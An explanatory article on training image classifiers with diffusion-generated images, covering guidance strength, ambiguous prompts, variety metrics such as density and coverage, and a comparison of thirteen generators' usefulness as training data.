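# Training on generated images and the risk of worse performance on real data

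## How generated images are made and used for training

Training on generated images means fitting an image classifier or other vision model to pictures from a generative model, either instead of photographs or alongside them. People do this mostly to save money and labour. ImageNet-1K, the standard benchmark for image recognition, holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and a set like that is expensive and laborious to collect and annotate. A text-to-image generator can produce as many labelled pictures of a class as computing time allows. However, generated images differ from photographs in content, variety and fine detail. This kind of mismatch between training and test data is called a distribution shift. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) notes that it can make a model worse on real images if people use generated ones indiscriminately.

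### Classifiers, loss and generalisation

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Many experiments on generated images use ResNet-50, a network from 2015 with about 25 million weights.

The loss $L(y,\hat{y})$ is the penalty for predicting $\hat{y}$ when the true label is $y$. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This works for marking a test but not for training, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, most often the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

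The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes with respect to every weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program moves the weights a small step the opposite way, then repeats with another batch of images. A training image influences the finished model only through the gradients it contributes. Two datasets that give the same gradients at every step would therefore train the same model, so researchers can compare datasets by comparing gradients. Labels matter for the same reason. Li, Mao and Matsui (2025) point out in *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* that a wrong label produces a misleading gradient.

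A low loss on the training images is not the goal, since a large network can simply memorise them. The goal is generalisation, meaning good performance on images the classifier has never met. Formally, one wants a classifier $f$ with low risk,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[L(y,f(x))\right],$$

the average loss over the distribution $p$ of images $x$ and labels $y$ that occur in the world. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so experimenters set some real images aside and count how many the trained classifier labels correctly. That share is the real test accuracy. Papers report it as top-1 accuracy, where the classifier's first guess must be right, or as top-5, where the right class need only be among its five best guesses. With ordinary data the training and test images both come from $p$. Generated images come from some other distribution, and a classifier can do very well on that one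 while doing badly on $p$.

### From a prompt to an image

Diffusion models and their close relatives, flow-based models, are now the dominant kinds of generator, according to a survey by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

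$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step $t$ increases, so $x_t$ is almost pure noise at late steps. The network predicts $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$, and its loss is the squared error of that prediction. Generation runs in reverse, starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing a little of the predicted noise, perhaps 50 times, until an image remains. Flow-based models instead learn a velocity that carries noise to an image along a smooth path.

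Adding and removing noise on every pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed latent space, and the Stable Diffusion family of generators follows their design. A separate encoder network first shrinks the image to a much smaller grid of numbers. With a shrinking factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. All noise is added and removed on that grid, and a decoder then turns the result back into pixels in a single pass.

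The compression loses some image information. Rombach and colleagues warned that reconstruction could become a bottleneck for tasks that need fine-grained accuracy in pixel space. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on classifiers by passing real photographs through the encoder and decoder of three generators, with no generation in between, and training on the result. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 73.0% to between 69.7% and 70.6%.

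A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and cross-attention inside the denoising network connects these vectors to the image being generated. Each location in the latent grid supplies a query, and each piece of the text supplies a key and a value. The location receives a mixture of the values, weighted by how well its query matches the keys. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), this lets every part of the picture draw on the relevant part of the prompt.

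One more setting matters a good deal for training data. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to make a generator follow its prompt more closely. While training the generator they dropped the condition at random, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At generation time they combined the two predictions:

$$\tilde\varepsilon=(1+w)\,\varepsilon(z_t,c)-w\,\varepsilon(z_t).$$

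Here $z_t$ is the noisy image or latent grid, $c$ is the prompt or class, and $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w=0$ the prompt has its ordinary influence. Larger values overshoot, pushing the image further in whatever direction separates the prompted prediction from the unprompted one. (The "guidance scale" in Stable Diffusion is $1+w$, so a scale of 1 means no guidance.)

Strong guidance gives clean, recognisable pictures that resemble one another. On ImageNet classes, Ho and Salimans found that the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the generated set is statistically closer to the real one, fell from 7.3 without guidance to 2.4 at a guidance strength of $w=0.3$, then rose to 21.5 at $w=4$. Over the same range, the inception score, which rewards images that a trained classifier recognises with confidence, rose from 82 to 421. Rombach and colleagues also found that guidance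 at a scale of 1.5 raised precision, roughly the share of generated images that look like real ones, from 0.71 to 0.87. It lowered recall, roughly the share of real images that the generated set comes close to, from 0.62 to 0.48.

People who want one good picture will accept less variety in exchange for quality, but a classifier needs the variety. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on Stable Diffusion images of 100 ImageNet classes, using only the class names as prompts. At the default guidance scale of 7.5, top-1 accuracy on real photographs was 43.1%. Lowering the scale to 2.0 raised accuracy to 63.5%, although the individual pictures looked slightly worse. Training on the real photographs gave 87.4%.

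### One image through the pipeline

The procedure in that experiment is typical. For the ImageNet class "pirate ship", the simplest prompt is the class name itself, though other researchers use a template such as "a photo of" followed by the name. Sariyildiz and colleagues noticed that the bare name tended to give cartoons and illustrations, and that adding the broader category, as in "pirate ship, ship", gave more natural scenes. The generator runs its 50 steps and the decoder produces a picture. A script saves it with the label "pirate ship" solely because the prompt contained those words. The script repeats this until every class has as many images as in the real dataset. The experimenters then train a ResNet-50 classifier on the generated images, freeze it, and test it on real photographs from the ImageNet validation set.

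In this process, each image takes its label from its prompt, and nobody checks that the image shows what the prompt asked for, such as a pirate ship. Sariyildiz and colleagues describe curation and annotation as "outsourced to a text-to-image generator". Li, Mao and Matsui use generated images as fixed reference points for correcting mistakes in human labels, because they consider labels taken from prompts to be accurate. That assumption is reasonable for many common objects, but it can fail. When Sariyildiz and colleagues asked for objects against varied backgrounds, some pictures showed the background and no object at all. An ambiguous class name can affect far more images. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) gives the example of "turnstile", for which one generator produced photographs of a band of that name.

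Sariyildiz and colleagues were inclined to tolerate occasional faulty images, comparing them to the distortions that engineers deliberately apply to training images to make a classifier more robust. Their results partly support this view, since the low-guidance sets contained more unrealistic images and trained better classifiers. But the argument applies only to scattered errors. If most of the images in a class show the wrong thing, the classifier has no correct majority to learn from.

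Such an error can also go unnoticed for a long time. The 2026 experiments of Adamkiewicz and colleagues selected the best version of each classifier by its loss on further generated images, as would be necessary if no real images were available. A classifier that had learned to label musicians as turnstiles would easily pass that check, and the error would show up only on real photographs.

### Testing the generator through the classifier

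The last step of the pipeline, training on generated images and testing on real ones, also tests the generator. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) gave this test its name and applied it to large ImageNet generators, though by the paper's count others had already proposed the idea at least four times.

If a generator reproduced the real distribution of images and labels exactly, a classifier trained on its output should do as well as one trained on photographs. If the classifier does clearly worse, the two distributions differ in some way that matters for recognition. Equal performance, however, does not show that the distributions match. A classifier would also do as well if the generator had merely memorised its training photographs. In principle, the same could be true if half the generator's images were perfect and the other half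 were unrelated noise, because noise that looks nothing like a photograph need not affect how the classifier treats photographs.

Measures of image quality do not reliably predict how well a classifier trained on generated images will perform on real photographs, so this has to be tested directly. Ravuri and Vinyals compared BigGAN-deep, then among the best generators by FID, with VQ-VAE-2, which had a much worse FID (38 against 12, where lower is better). Classifiers trained on VQ-VAE-2 images nevertheless reached 54.8% accuracy on real photographs, against 42.7% for BigGAN-deep. Both generators are now obsolete, but researchers still use much the same test. Adamkiewicz and colleagues ran it on thirteen openly available generators released between 2022 and 2025. They generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes at a guidance scale of 2.0, and tested on 50 real photographs per class.

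### Replacing, adding and recirculating

The training described so far is generated-only, meaning that generated images replace the real ones entirely. It suits cases where photographs are unavailable, for instance because they are private. It is also the hardest setting, because the training set has no real images to correct the generator's errors.

More often, people have some real images and want more, so they train on real and generated images together, which is called mixed training. The question is whether adding generated images improves on training with the real ones alone. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, find two practices in the literature. Some researchers add the generated images to the real set, and others keep the set the same size but swap a real image for a generated one with a fixed probability during training.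 Although the second practice replaces some real images, it still counts as mixed training because the model also trains on real ones.

Many methods for mixed training generate images from a real photograph instead of from pure noise. They add some noise to the photograph and then have the generator remove it. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise is added. At low strength, the result stays close to the photograph, so the photograph's label is likely to still fit. Higher strength gives more variety but also raises the risk that the content has changed.

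Unlike the other two uses, recirculation can happen without anyone intending it. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on more than two billion image and caption pairs scraped from the internet and filtered automatically. Generated images that people have since posted online can enter the next such collection, so later generators learn partly from the output of earlier ones. The risk is that the generators themselves undergo model collapse, a progressive loss of variety or accuracy over several rounds of training. Evidence about one use does not automatically apply to another. For example, images too uniform to replace photographs might still be helpful when added to them, and the effects of ten rounds of training cannot be determined from a single round.

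### Federated learning and uneven data

Two measures of the quality of generated data come from federated learning, a method of training one shared model across many devices that keep their data and send only model updates to a server. In each round the server sends out the current weights, some of the devices train on their own images, and the server averages the weights they return, usually counting devices with more images more heavily. One person's phone may hold mostly pictures of dogs and another's mostly pictures of food. Such data are called non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"), which *Federated Optimization* (2015) explains as local data that are "far from being a representative sample of the overall distribution". Devices with such different data change the shared weights in conflicting ways, which slows training and lowers accuracy. A common measure of this unevenness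 is the class-share distance, the sum over classes of the absolute difference between a device's class proportions and the overall ones. It runs from 0 to 2, and the federated-learning papers call it earth mover's distance. With ten equally common classes, a device that holds only one of them scores 0.9 for that class and 0.1 for each of the other nine, or 1.8 in all. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) traces the loss of accuracy to this distance. Generated images can supply what the devices lack, but class shares count a poor picture of a dog the same as a good photograph of one. Qiang, Chang and Liang (2025), in *AIGC-assisted Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence*, therefore name two further quantities for estimating quality: local learning error, the error a device's model should reach on its own data given the number of samples, and an upper bound on the gradient difference,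 a limit on how much the gradients from two datasets can differ at the same weights.

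## When a prompt has more than one meaning

Many English nouns name more than one thing, so a prompt containing only a class name may not specify which one the generator should draw. "Apple" may produce the fruit or an iPhone, and "beetle" may produce an insect or a Volkswagen. Qiang and colleagues use these two examples to explain why generated data vary in quality. Because each image takes its label from its prompt, a picture of the car enters the training set with the label meant for the insect.

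The problem with ambiguous prompts starts in the text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to place a picture and its matching text close together in one vector space. According to *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), CLIP represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its separate meanings, and the denoising network works from that sum. The resulting picture usually shows one meaning but sometimes shows both. For example, one image for "beetle" showed a car in the form of an insect.

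### Homonyms, misreadings and the wrong style

In *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023) distinguish three faults, the first of which comes from homonyms. "Sorrel" in ImageNet means a horse of that colour, but the generator drew the plant. The picture matches the prompt but is a wrong example of the class.

A misreading occurs when a prompt is clear enough to a person but the generator produces something else. The paper's example is "carpenter's plane", a tool for smoothing wood, which the generator rendered as wooden aircraft. "Plane" alone is ambiguous, but "carpenter's" should have made the meaning clear.

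The third fault is a mismatch in style. The prompt "toucan" produced mostly drawings of the right bird, whereas the ImageNet pictures are mostly photographs. The drawings are correctly labeled, so this is distribution shift without label noise (wrong labels in the training data).

Extra words in the prompt can resolve a homonym, but they may do little when CLIP represents a word wrongly. *Diversity and Diffusion* (Marwood, Baluja and Alon, 2023) examined two classes that Stable Diffusion 1.5 could not draw. Its hammers were mostly incoherent objects, and its nails were screws, nuts and bolts. To find the cause, the researchers matched images to the nearest of the 1,000 class prompts in CLIP's embedding space. On average, 70% of real photographs matched the correct prompt, but only 14% of real hammers and 58% of real nails did. The generated "nails" matched the nail prompt 84% of the time,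 so the error for that class was in CLIP's vector, which the generator had followed accurately.

Marwood and colleagues also found a mismatch that comes from the dataset. ImageNet's "whiskey jug" photographs show clay jars with distinctive labels, a narrower category than the phrase suggests, so a generator can produce good images of whiskey jugs that do not resemble the test images.

### The 105 clarified classes

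In the same work, Marwood and colleagues measured how much harm ambiguity does across ImageNet. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a guidance scale of 7.5, to generate 1,200 training images and 50 evaluation images for each of the 1,000 classes, or 1.25 million in all. Their prompts came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English whose entries define the ImageNet classes. An entry lists synonyms, as in "African chameleon, Chamaeleo chamaeleon", so these prompts were already more precise than short class names. Even so, "drake", a male duck in ImageNet, produced pictures of the rapper.

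To find the faulty classes, they generated 50 images per class and ran them through a classifier trained on real ImageNet photographs. They then checked the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy by hand. Where they judged that ambiguity alone explained the failure, they changed the prompt as little as possible, which gave 105 new prompts. They regenerated the images for those classes, left the other 895 classes as they were, and trained and tested again.

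| Trained on | Tested on | Original prompts | 105 prompts clarified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | Real photographs | 23.0% | 26.3% |
| Real photographs | Generated images | 68.5% | 72.2% |
| Generated images | Generated images | 98.5% | 98.8% |

The 3.3-point gain is an average over all 1,000 classes. If all of it came from the 105 corrected classes, their accuracy rose by an average of about 31 points ($3.3/0.105$), roughly the change from almost zero to slightly above the new overall average of 26.3%.

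But ambiguity explains only a small part of the shortfall. The same network trained on real photographs reached 80.8%, so the new prompts closed about 6% of the gap. Keeping those prompts and lowering the guidance scale to 2.5 raised accuracy much further, to 43.4%. The problem was barely visible in a test on further generated images, where the classifier still scored 98.5% with 105 ambiguous prompts in the set.

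### Why these mistakes do not average out

Suppose that a generated training set has 100 classes with 1,000 images each, and that 400 of the images labelled "beetle" show Volkswagens. Only 0.4% of the whole set is wrong. Suppose also that "car" is one of the other classes and that 100 of its images show similar small, round cars. A classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss does best when its probabilities match the shares of the labels among pictures of a given kind. For pictures of small, round cars, that share is

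$$P(\text{beetle}\mid\text{small round car})=\frac{400}{400+100}=0.8.$$

The classifier will therefore label a real photograph of such a car as a beetle. Doubling the dataset leaves the fraction at $800/(800+200) = 0.8$, so more images from the same prompts only make the classifier's estimate of this wrong value more precise.

Much of the damage in this example is to the car class. The classifier loses 40% of its beetle examples, but all 600 insect pictures still have the right label, so it may recognise real beetles fairly well. It would be far worse if every picture showed a car, because the beetle class would then have no correct examples. This is close to what happened with "drake".

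Suppose the errors are instead spread evenly, so that 40% of the images in every class show an object picked at random from the other 99 classes. The set then has 40,000 wrong images, a hundred times as many as before. Yet insect pictures appear 600 times under "beetle" and only about 4 times under each other label. With ten times as many images, the counts are 6,000 and about 40. The correct label stays far ahead, and the larger sample makes its lead more reliable. Similarly, the gradients from scattered mistakes pull the weights in many directions and largely cancel, while those from 400 cars labelled "beetle" all pull in the same direction. A small dataset with 40% random errors would still train a poor classifier, because a large network can memorise the errors, but in that case more data helps.

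Experiments with larger generated sets fit this account. When Sariyildiz and colleagues made their 100-class set ten times larger, accuracy on real photographs rose from 64.8% to 72.4%. It was still 72.4% at twenty times the original size and 73.3% at fifty times, compared with 87.4% for real training images. These results do not prove the account, because any fault that repeats across images, including a lack of variety, would produce such a plateau.

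### Tests on newer generators

Kaskov and colleagues tested eleven open generators newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022. The generators, which included Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1 and CogView 4, each produced 50 images for each of 171 homonyms. Human raters found that about 5% of the images showed two or more meanings of the word together. Larger generators did no better than smaller ones.

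For training, the large differences between words matter more than the average. Raters saw more than one meaning in 57% of the images for "diamond" and in none for "anchor". For "spur", 81% of the images showed none of the listed meanings. Characters from popular culture also appeared, often Batman for "bat" and the cartoon character Stitch for "stitch".

An image that shows only the wrong meaning of a prompt is a more common problem than one that mixes two meanings, and perhaps a more harmful one. Kaskov and colleagues measured how often this happens with prompts translated from Russian. They took 37 meanings that have separate words in Russian but share 17 words in English, and generated images from the English translations with one generator, Playground 2.5. Half of the images showed a meaning that the Russian word does not have. That rate is about what one should expect, because the English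 word alone doesn't show which meaning was intended. A generator that always drew the same meaning for each English word would be wrong for 20 of the 37 meanings, or 54%.

Better prompt following does not remove the problem either, since a portrait of the rapper is a fair response to "drake". Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer generators scored higher on standard tests of how well images match their prompts, but produced worse training sets when the prompt was only a class name. They attribute this mostly to a narrower range of images, and did not measure the effect of ambiguity separately.

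### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to add words from a dictionary to the prompt. For the class "papillon", a breed of toy spaniel, Stable Diffusion drew butterflies, because *papillon* is French for butterfly. Sariyildiz and colleagues appended either the parent category from WordNet, giving "papillon, toy spaniel", or the full definition, and the model then drew the dog. At a guidance scale of 7.5, accuracy over their 100 classes rose from 43.1% to 46.9% with parent categories and to 47.9% with definitions. At a scale of 2.0, accuracy was 63.5% with the class name alone, 63.4% with parent categories and 64.8% with definitions. The added words are therefore worth including, but they improve accuracy by only about one point at most when the guidance scale is well chosen. The method also requires a record of which meaning each class has.

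A language model can write longer prompts, but it needs to be given the intended meaning. Kaskov and colleagues asked one to expand each of their 171 words into a sentence or two. Given only "bass", it described a fish leaping from a lake, which would produce the wrong images for a class of bass guitars. In human ratings of one generator, expansion reduced the share of images with two meanings only from 5.5% to 5.0%. It worked much better in the Russian test, where the language model received the unambiguous Russian word before translation and the share of images with the wrong meaning fell from 50% to 22%.

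A caption of a real photograph can show which meaning of a class name is intended. In *Image Captions are Natural Prompts for Training Data Synthesis*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a captioning model over the ImageNet training photographs and appended each caption to the class name. Stable Diffusion had often treated "jay" as a person's name, and a caption such as "a bird perched on a metal bird feeder" corrected this. They kept the class name because a caption may call both a tench and a goldfish "fish". Adding captions raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained only on generated images from 45.2% to 54.1% on real ImageNet photographs. Captions also supply typical backgrounds and actions, so only part of this gain comes from resolving ambiguity, and detailed captions can reduce the variety of the images.

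Using captions as prompts requires real photographs, or at least suitable text about them. Lei and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by captioning a first batch of generated images and using those captions as prompts. On 100 classes at a guidance scale of 1.5, accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 54.4% for plain prompts and 61.6% for captions of real photographs. This is not surprising, since if a prompt for the bird "jay" produces an image of a man, the caption will describe a man. Computing time matters less for the captions than for the images, which took about 350 GPU-hours for each set the size of ImageNet.

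A more direct remedy is to give the generator a real photograph of the class. Some versions of Stable Diffusion accept the CLIP vector of an image alongside the prompt, and a photograph of a sorrel horse makes the model unlikely to generate the plant instead. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues used this method to add images to the small classes in mixed training on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have over a thousand photographs and others as few as five. Accuracy on real test images was 57.9% with text prompts alone and 58.9% when each prompt came with a random photograph of its class.

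Giving the generator a photograph also makes its images too similar to that photograph. On the validation images, coverage (the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood in a feature space) fell from 0.690 to 0.676, and accuracy on the rarest classes fell from 50.7% to 49.5%. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues then applied dropout, setting a random part of the photograph's vector to zero for each generated image. Coverage rose to 0.722 and accuracy on the rarest classes to 54.8%.

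Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025), in *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation*, took this further by splicing together the vectors of two photographs of the same class before applying dropout. In a trial on 90 classes, accuracy rose from 63.0% with a single unaltered photograph to 66.9%, and from 55.3% to 63.5% on the classes with the fewest photographs. On all of ImageNet-LT, accuracy was 59.6%, less than two points higher than with text prompts alone. The amount of dropout has to be chosen carefully, because the images all resembled the photograph when there was none, while complete dropout removed the photograph's influence and the wrong objects and styles returned. The method adds almost no computation to generation, but it needs correctly labelled photographs of every class.

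The last option is to use an image-text model such as CLIP to reject generated pictures that do not match their class. If 40% of a class is wrong, even a perfect filter needs about 1,670 images to keep 1,000, and if the whole class is wrong, no images remain. Real filters can also make the same mistakes as the generator. In the matching test by Marwood and colleagues, CLIP accepted most of the screws and bolts as nails and failed to recognise 86% of real hammers, so a filter built on it would keep screws and bolts in the nail class and discard good pictures of hammers.

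Kaskov and colleagues found almost no correlation between CLIP scores and human judgements of whether an image mixed two meanings. A larger vision-language model, asked to reason through each image ten times, agreed with the human raters on 92% of images, which is lower than the score of about 95% it would have got by answering "one meaning" every time.

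## Missing variety and damaged fine detail

A classifier trained on generated images may do far worse on photographs than one trained on photographs, even if every generated image shows the right object. One cause is a lack of variety. The generator may show the object in much the same way every time, for instance centred, facing the camera and in front of a blurred background. Another cause is that fine detail, such as the grain of fur or fabric, may differ from what a camera records.

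### Density and coverage

To measure variety, researchers first run each image through a network that has already learned from real images. The network turns the image into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and images with similar content get similar vectors. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, defined density and coverage on these vectors. Both measures start from a sphere around each real image, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. With $N$ real images, $M$ generated images $Y_j$, and $B_i$ for the sphere around real image $i$,

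$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[Y_j\in B_i],\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{some }Y_j\in B_i].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Density is therefore the average number of spheres that a generated image falls in, divided by $k$. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their sphere.

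Real feature vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses one number per image. Six photographs of koalas are at positions 1, 2, 5, 6, 11 and 13, and $k=1$. The spheres are then the intervals 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 5 to 7, 9 to 13 and 11 to 15. Three sets of six generated images would score as follows.

| Positions of the generated images | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5, 10, 14 | 6/6 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |
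| 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.6, 5.7, 5.8 | 12/6 = 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 3.5, 6.5, 8, 8.5, 16, 17 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The generated images in the top row are spread out like the photographs. In the middle row, every generated image closely resembles a real one, but four of the six photographs have no generated image near them. In the bottom row, most of the generated images are not close to any real image. A density above 1 is therefore not a sign of a good set if coverage is low.

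Naeem and colleagues proved that, for two large sets of equal size drawn from the same distribution, density averages 1 and coverage approaches $1-1/2^k$. The coverage limit is only 0.5 at $k=1$, so they recommend $k=5$, which gives about 0.97.

Density has known weaknesses. If the example had one more photograph at position 30, that photograph's sphere would run from 13 to 47, and a generated image at 20 would add to the score despite resembling no photograph. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) describes a case where such stray real images inflate density, and proposes a version that limits the size of the spheres. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) calls density unreliable for increasingly large samples. The scores also depend on the network that supplies the features, so comparing densities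 from different papers makes little sense.

### Why generated images cluster around typical cases

Guidance is the best understood cause. According to Ho and Salimans, guidance of strength $w$ aims for roughly the distribution

$$\tilde p(x\mid c)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)^w,$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$. An image that could belong to another class becomes rarer as $w$ grows. Suppose that 70% of koala photographs are clear portraits with $p(c\mid x)=0.99$, and that 30% show a koala half hidden by leaves, with $p(c\mid x)=0.5$. At a guidance scale of 2.0, where $w=1$, the share of half-hidden koalas falls to

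$$\frac{0.3\times0.5}{0.7\times0.99+0.3\times0.5}\approx 18\%.$$

At the common default scale of 7.5 it is about 0.5%. Yet a classifier needs the half-hidden koalas to learn where the class ends.

Ho and Salimans illustrated the same effect with three classes of points in a plane. As guidance increased, each class moved away from the others and shrank into a smaller region. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a proof that real samplers deviate from the formula even in a very simple case. Still, *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) uses mixtures of Gaussian distributions to explain why guidance makes samples easier to classify and less diverse.

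Some clustering happens without guidance or prompts. In *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added noise to each photograph up to a chosen step out of 100, then had the model remove it. At step 100, the model started from pure noise. Classifiers trained on the resulting images did steadily worse on real test images as the chosen step increased.

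| Noise steps | 0 (real) | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real test accuracy | 89.5% | 88.8% | 87.4% | 85.8% | 84.2% |

Individual images were hard to tell from photographs, and a pixel-based detector identified fully generated ones with only 56% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. But as the number of steps rose, recall fell and the predictions of a classifier trained on photographs became more confident. The features of the generated images clustered in the middle of the real images' features and covered the edges poorly.

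Yamaguchi and Fukuda suggest that this happens because each denoising step moves an image towards higher probability, so that many steps carry it towards a peak, or mode, of the distribution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sampling rule also adds fresh noise, as they point out. With an exact gradient and small enough steps, the noise and the movement towards higher probability would balance and reproduce the real distribution. The clustering more likely comes from errors in what the network learned or from the limited number of steps.

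Developers further reduce variety when they tune generators to produce attractive pictures. They train a reward model on people's choices between images, then adjust the generator to raise the reward. The reward model scores each picture separately, so the generator isn't penalized for giving every picture the same high-scoring look. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on FLUX.1-dev, an open generator from 2024. A tuning method called Flow-GRPO raised the reward from 0.310 to 0.367, but a score for the range of artistic styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044. Scores for variety in faces, layout and lighting also got worse, although the prompts explicitly asked for variety.

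They attribute this to the reward model's bias towards smooth, glossy pictures. When they corrected for the bias, the style score rose to 0.253, higher than before any tuning, and the reward still reached 0.343. Tuning for human preference therefore does not have to reduce variety, at least by these measures, which the researchers designed themselves. They did not test the images as training data.

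The captions used to train a generator may also matter. Many recent generators learn partly from long descriptions written by vision-language models, so a bare class name is unlike much of the text they were trained on. In *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025) tested a toy version of this problem. They trained a diffusion model on four clusters of points labelled "white dog", "black dog", "white cat" and "black cat", then prompted it with "cat". A correct output would sample white cats and black cats in the right proportions, which diffusion training does not teach the model to do. With guidance at a scale of 3, the model produced points between the two cat clusters, where there was almost no training data. The Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct kinds of sample in a set, was 1.03 with guidance and 1.43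 without it, compared with 1.82 for the real cats. A model trained on the general labels did much better at the opposite task, combining "black" and "dog" without having seen them together.

Comparisons of real generators are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues found that images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were statistically closer to real ones than those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, even though the newer generator scored higher for attractiveness and for following the prompt. In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) had already found the same trade-off in four earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, where the newer versions gained realism or followed prompts more closely but lost diversity.

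Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2023) showed in *Diversity is Definitely Needed* that classifiers need the missing variety. They took the CLIP vectors of 60 real photographs per CIFAR-10 class and used Stable Diffusion to generate images from blends of them. Blends of all 60 vectors lie close to the average, while blends of three chosen at random are more spread out. On real photographs, classifiers reached 35.0% accuracy when trained on images from the 60-vector blends and 52.6% when trained on images from the three-vector blends. Both sets used the same photographs and generator, so variety is the most likely reason for the difference.

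They also tried prompts without any real photographs. Choosing the guidance scale at random between 1 and 5 raised accuracy from 60.5% to 72.9%, though about three points of that gain may come from a better way of shrinking the images. Asking for ten styles, including posters, sketches and stick figures, raised accuracy to 68.0%, even though about 90% of those images were not realistic. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so these experiments provide little evidence about fine detail.

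### Thirteen generators compared

Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared image generators on both variety and detail. For each generator, they trained a ResNet-50 on 100,000 generated images, first with only the class name as the prompt and then with detailed captions. They mostly give the number of generators as thirteen, but they give it as fourteen in the conclusion and list only twelve in the set-up. In the appendix, they report accuracies for thirteen, including Stable Diffusion 3.0, which is missing from the set-up. The fourteenth may be a generator labelled "pixelart", which appears only in sample pictures.

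These are the results for class-name prompts. "SD" stands for Stable Diffusion, and the last column gives accuracy on further images from the same generator.

| Training images | Year | Real test accuracy | Accuracy on its own generator's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| SD 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| SD 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
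| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| SD 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| SD 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| SD 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

No later generator matched Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest in the test. The paper calls the decline consistent, which is a little too strong, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than versions 2.1 and XL. Three of the four lowest scores belong to the two "Turbo" models and Flux-schnell, which their developers compressed to work in about four steps. Each did worse than its slower counterpart. Without these three, the decline is less steep but remains. It also appeared with three other classifier designs: ViT-Ti,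 ConvNeXt-Ti and Swin-Ti.

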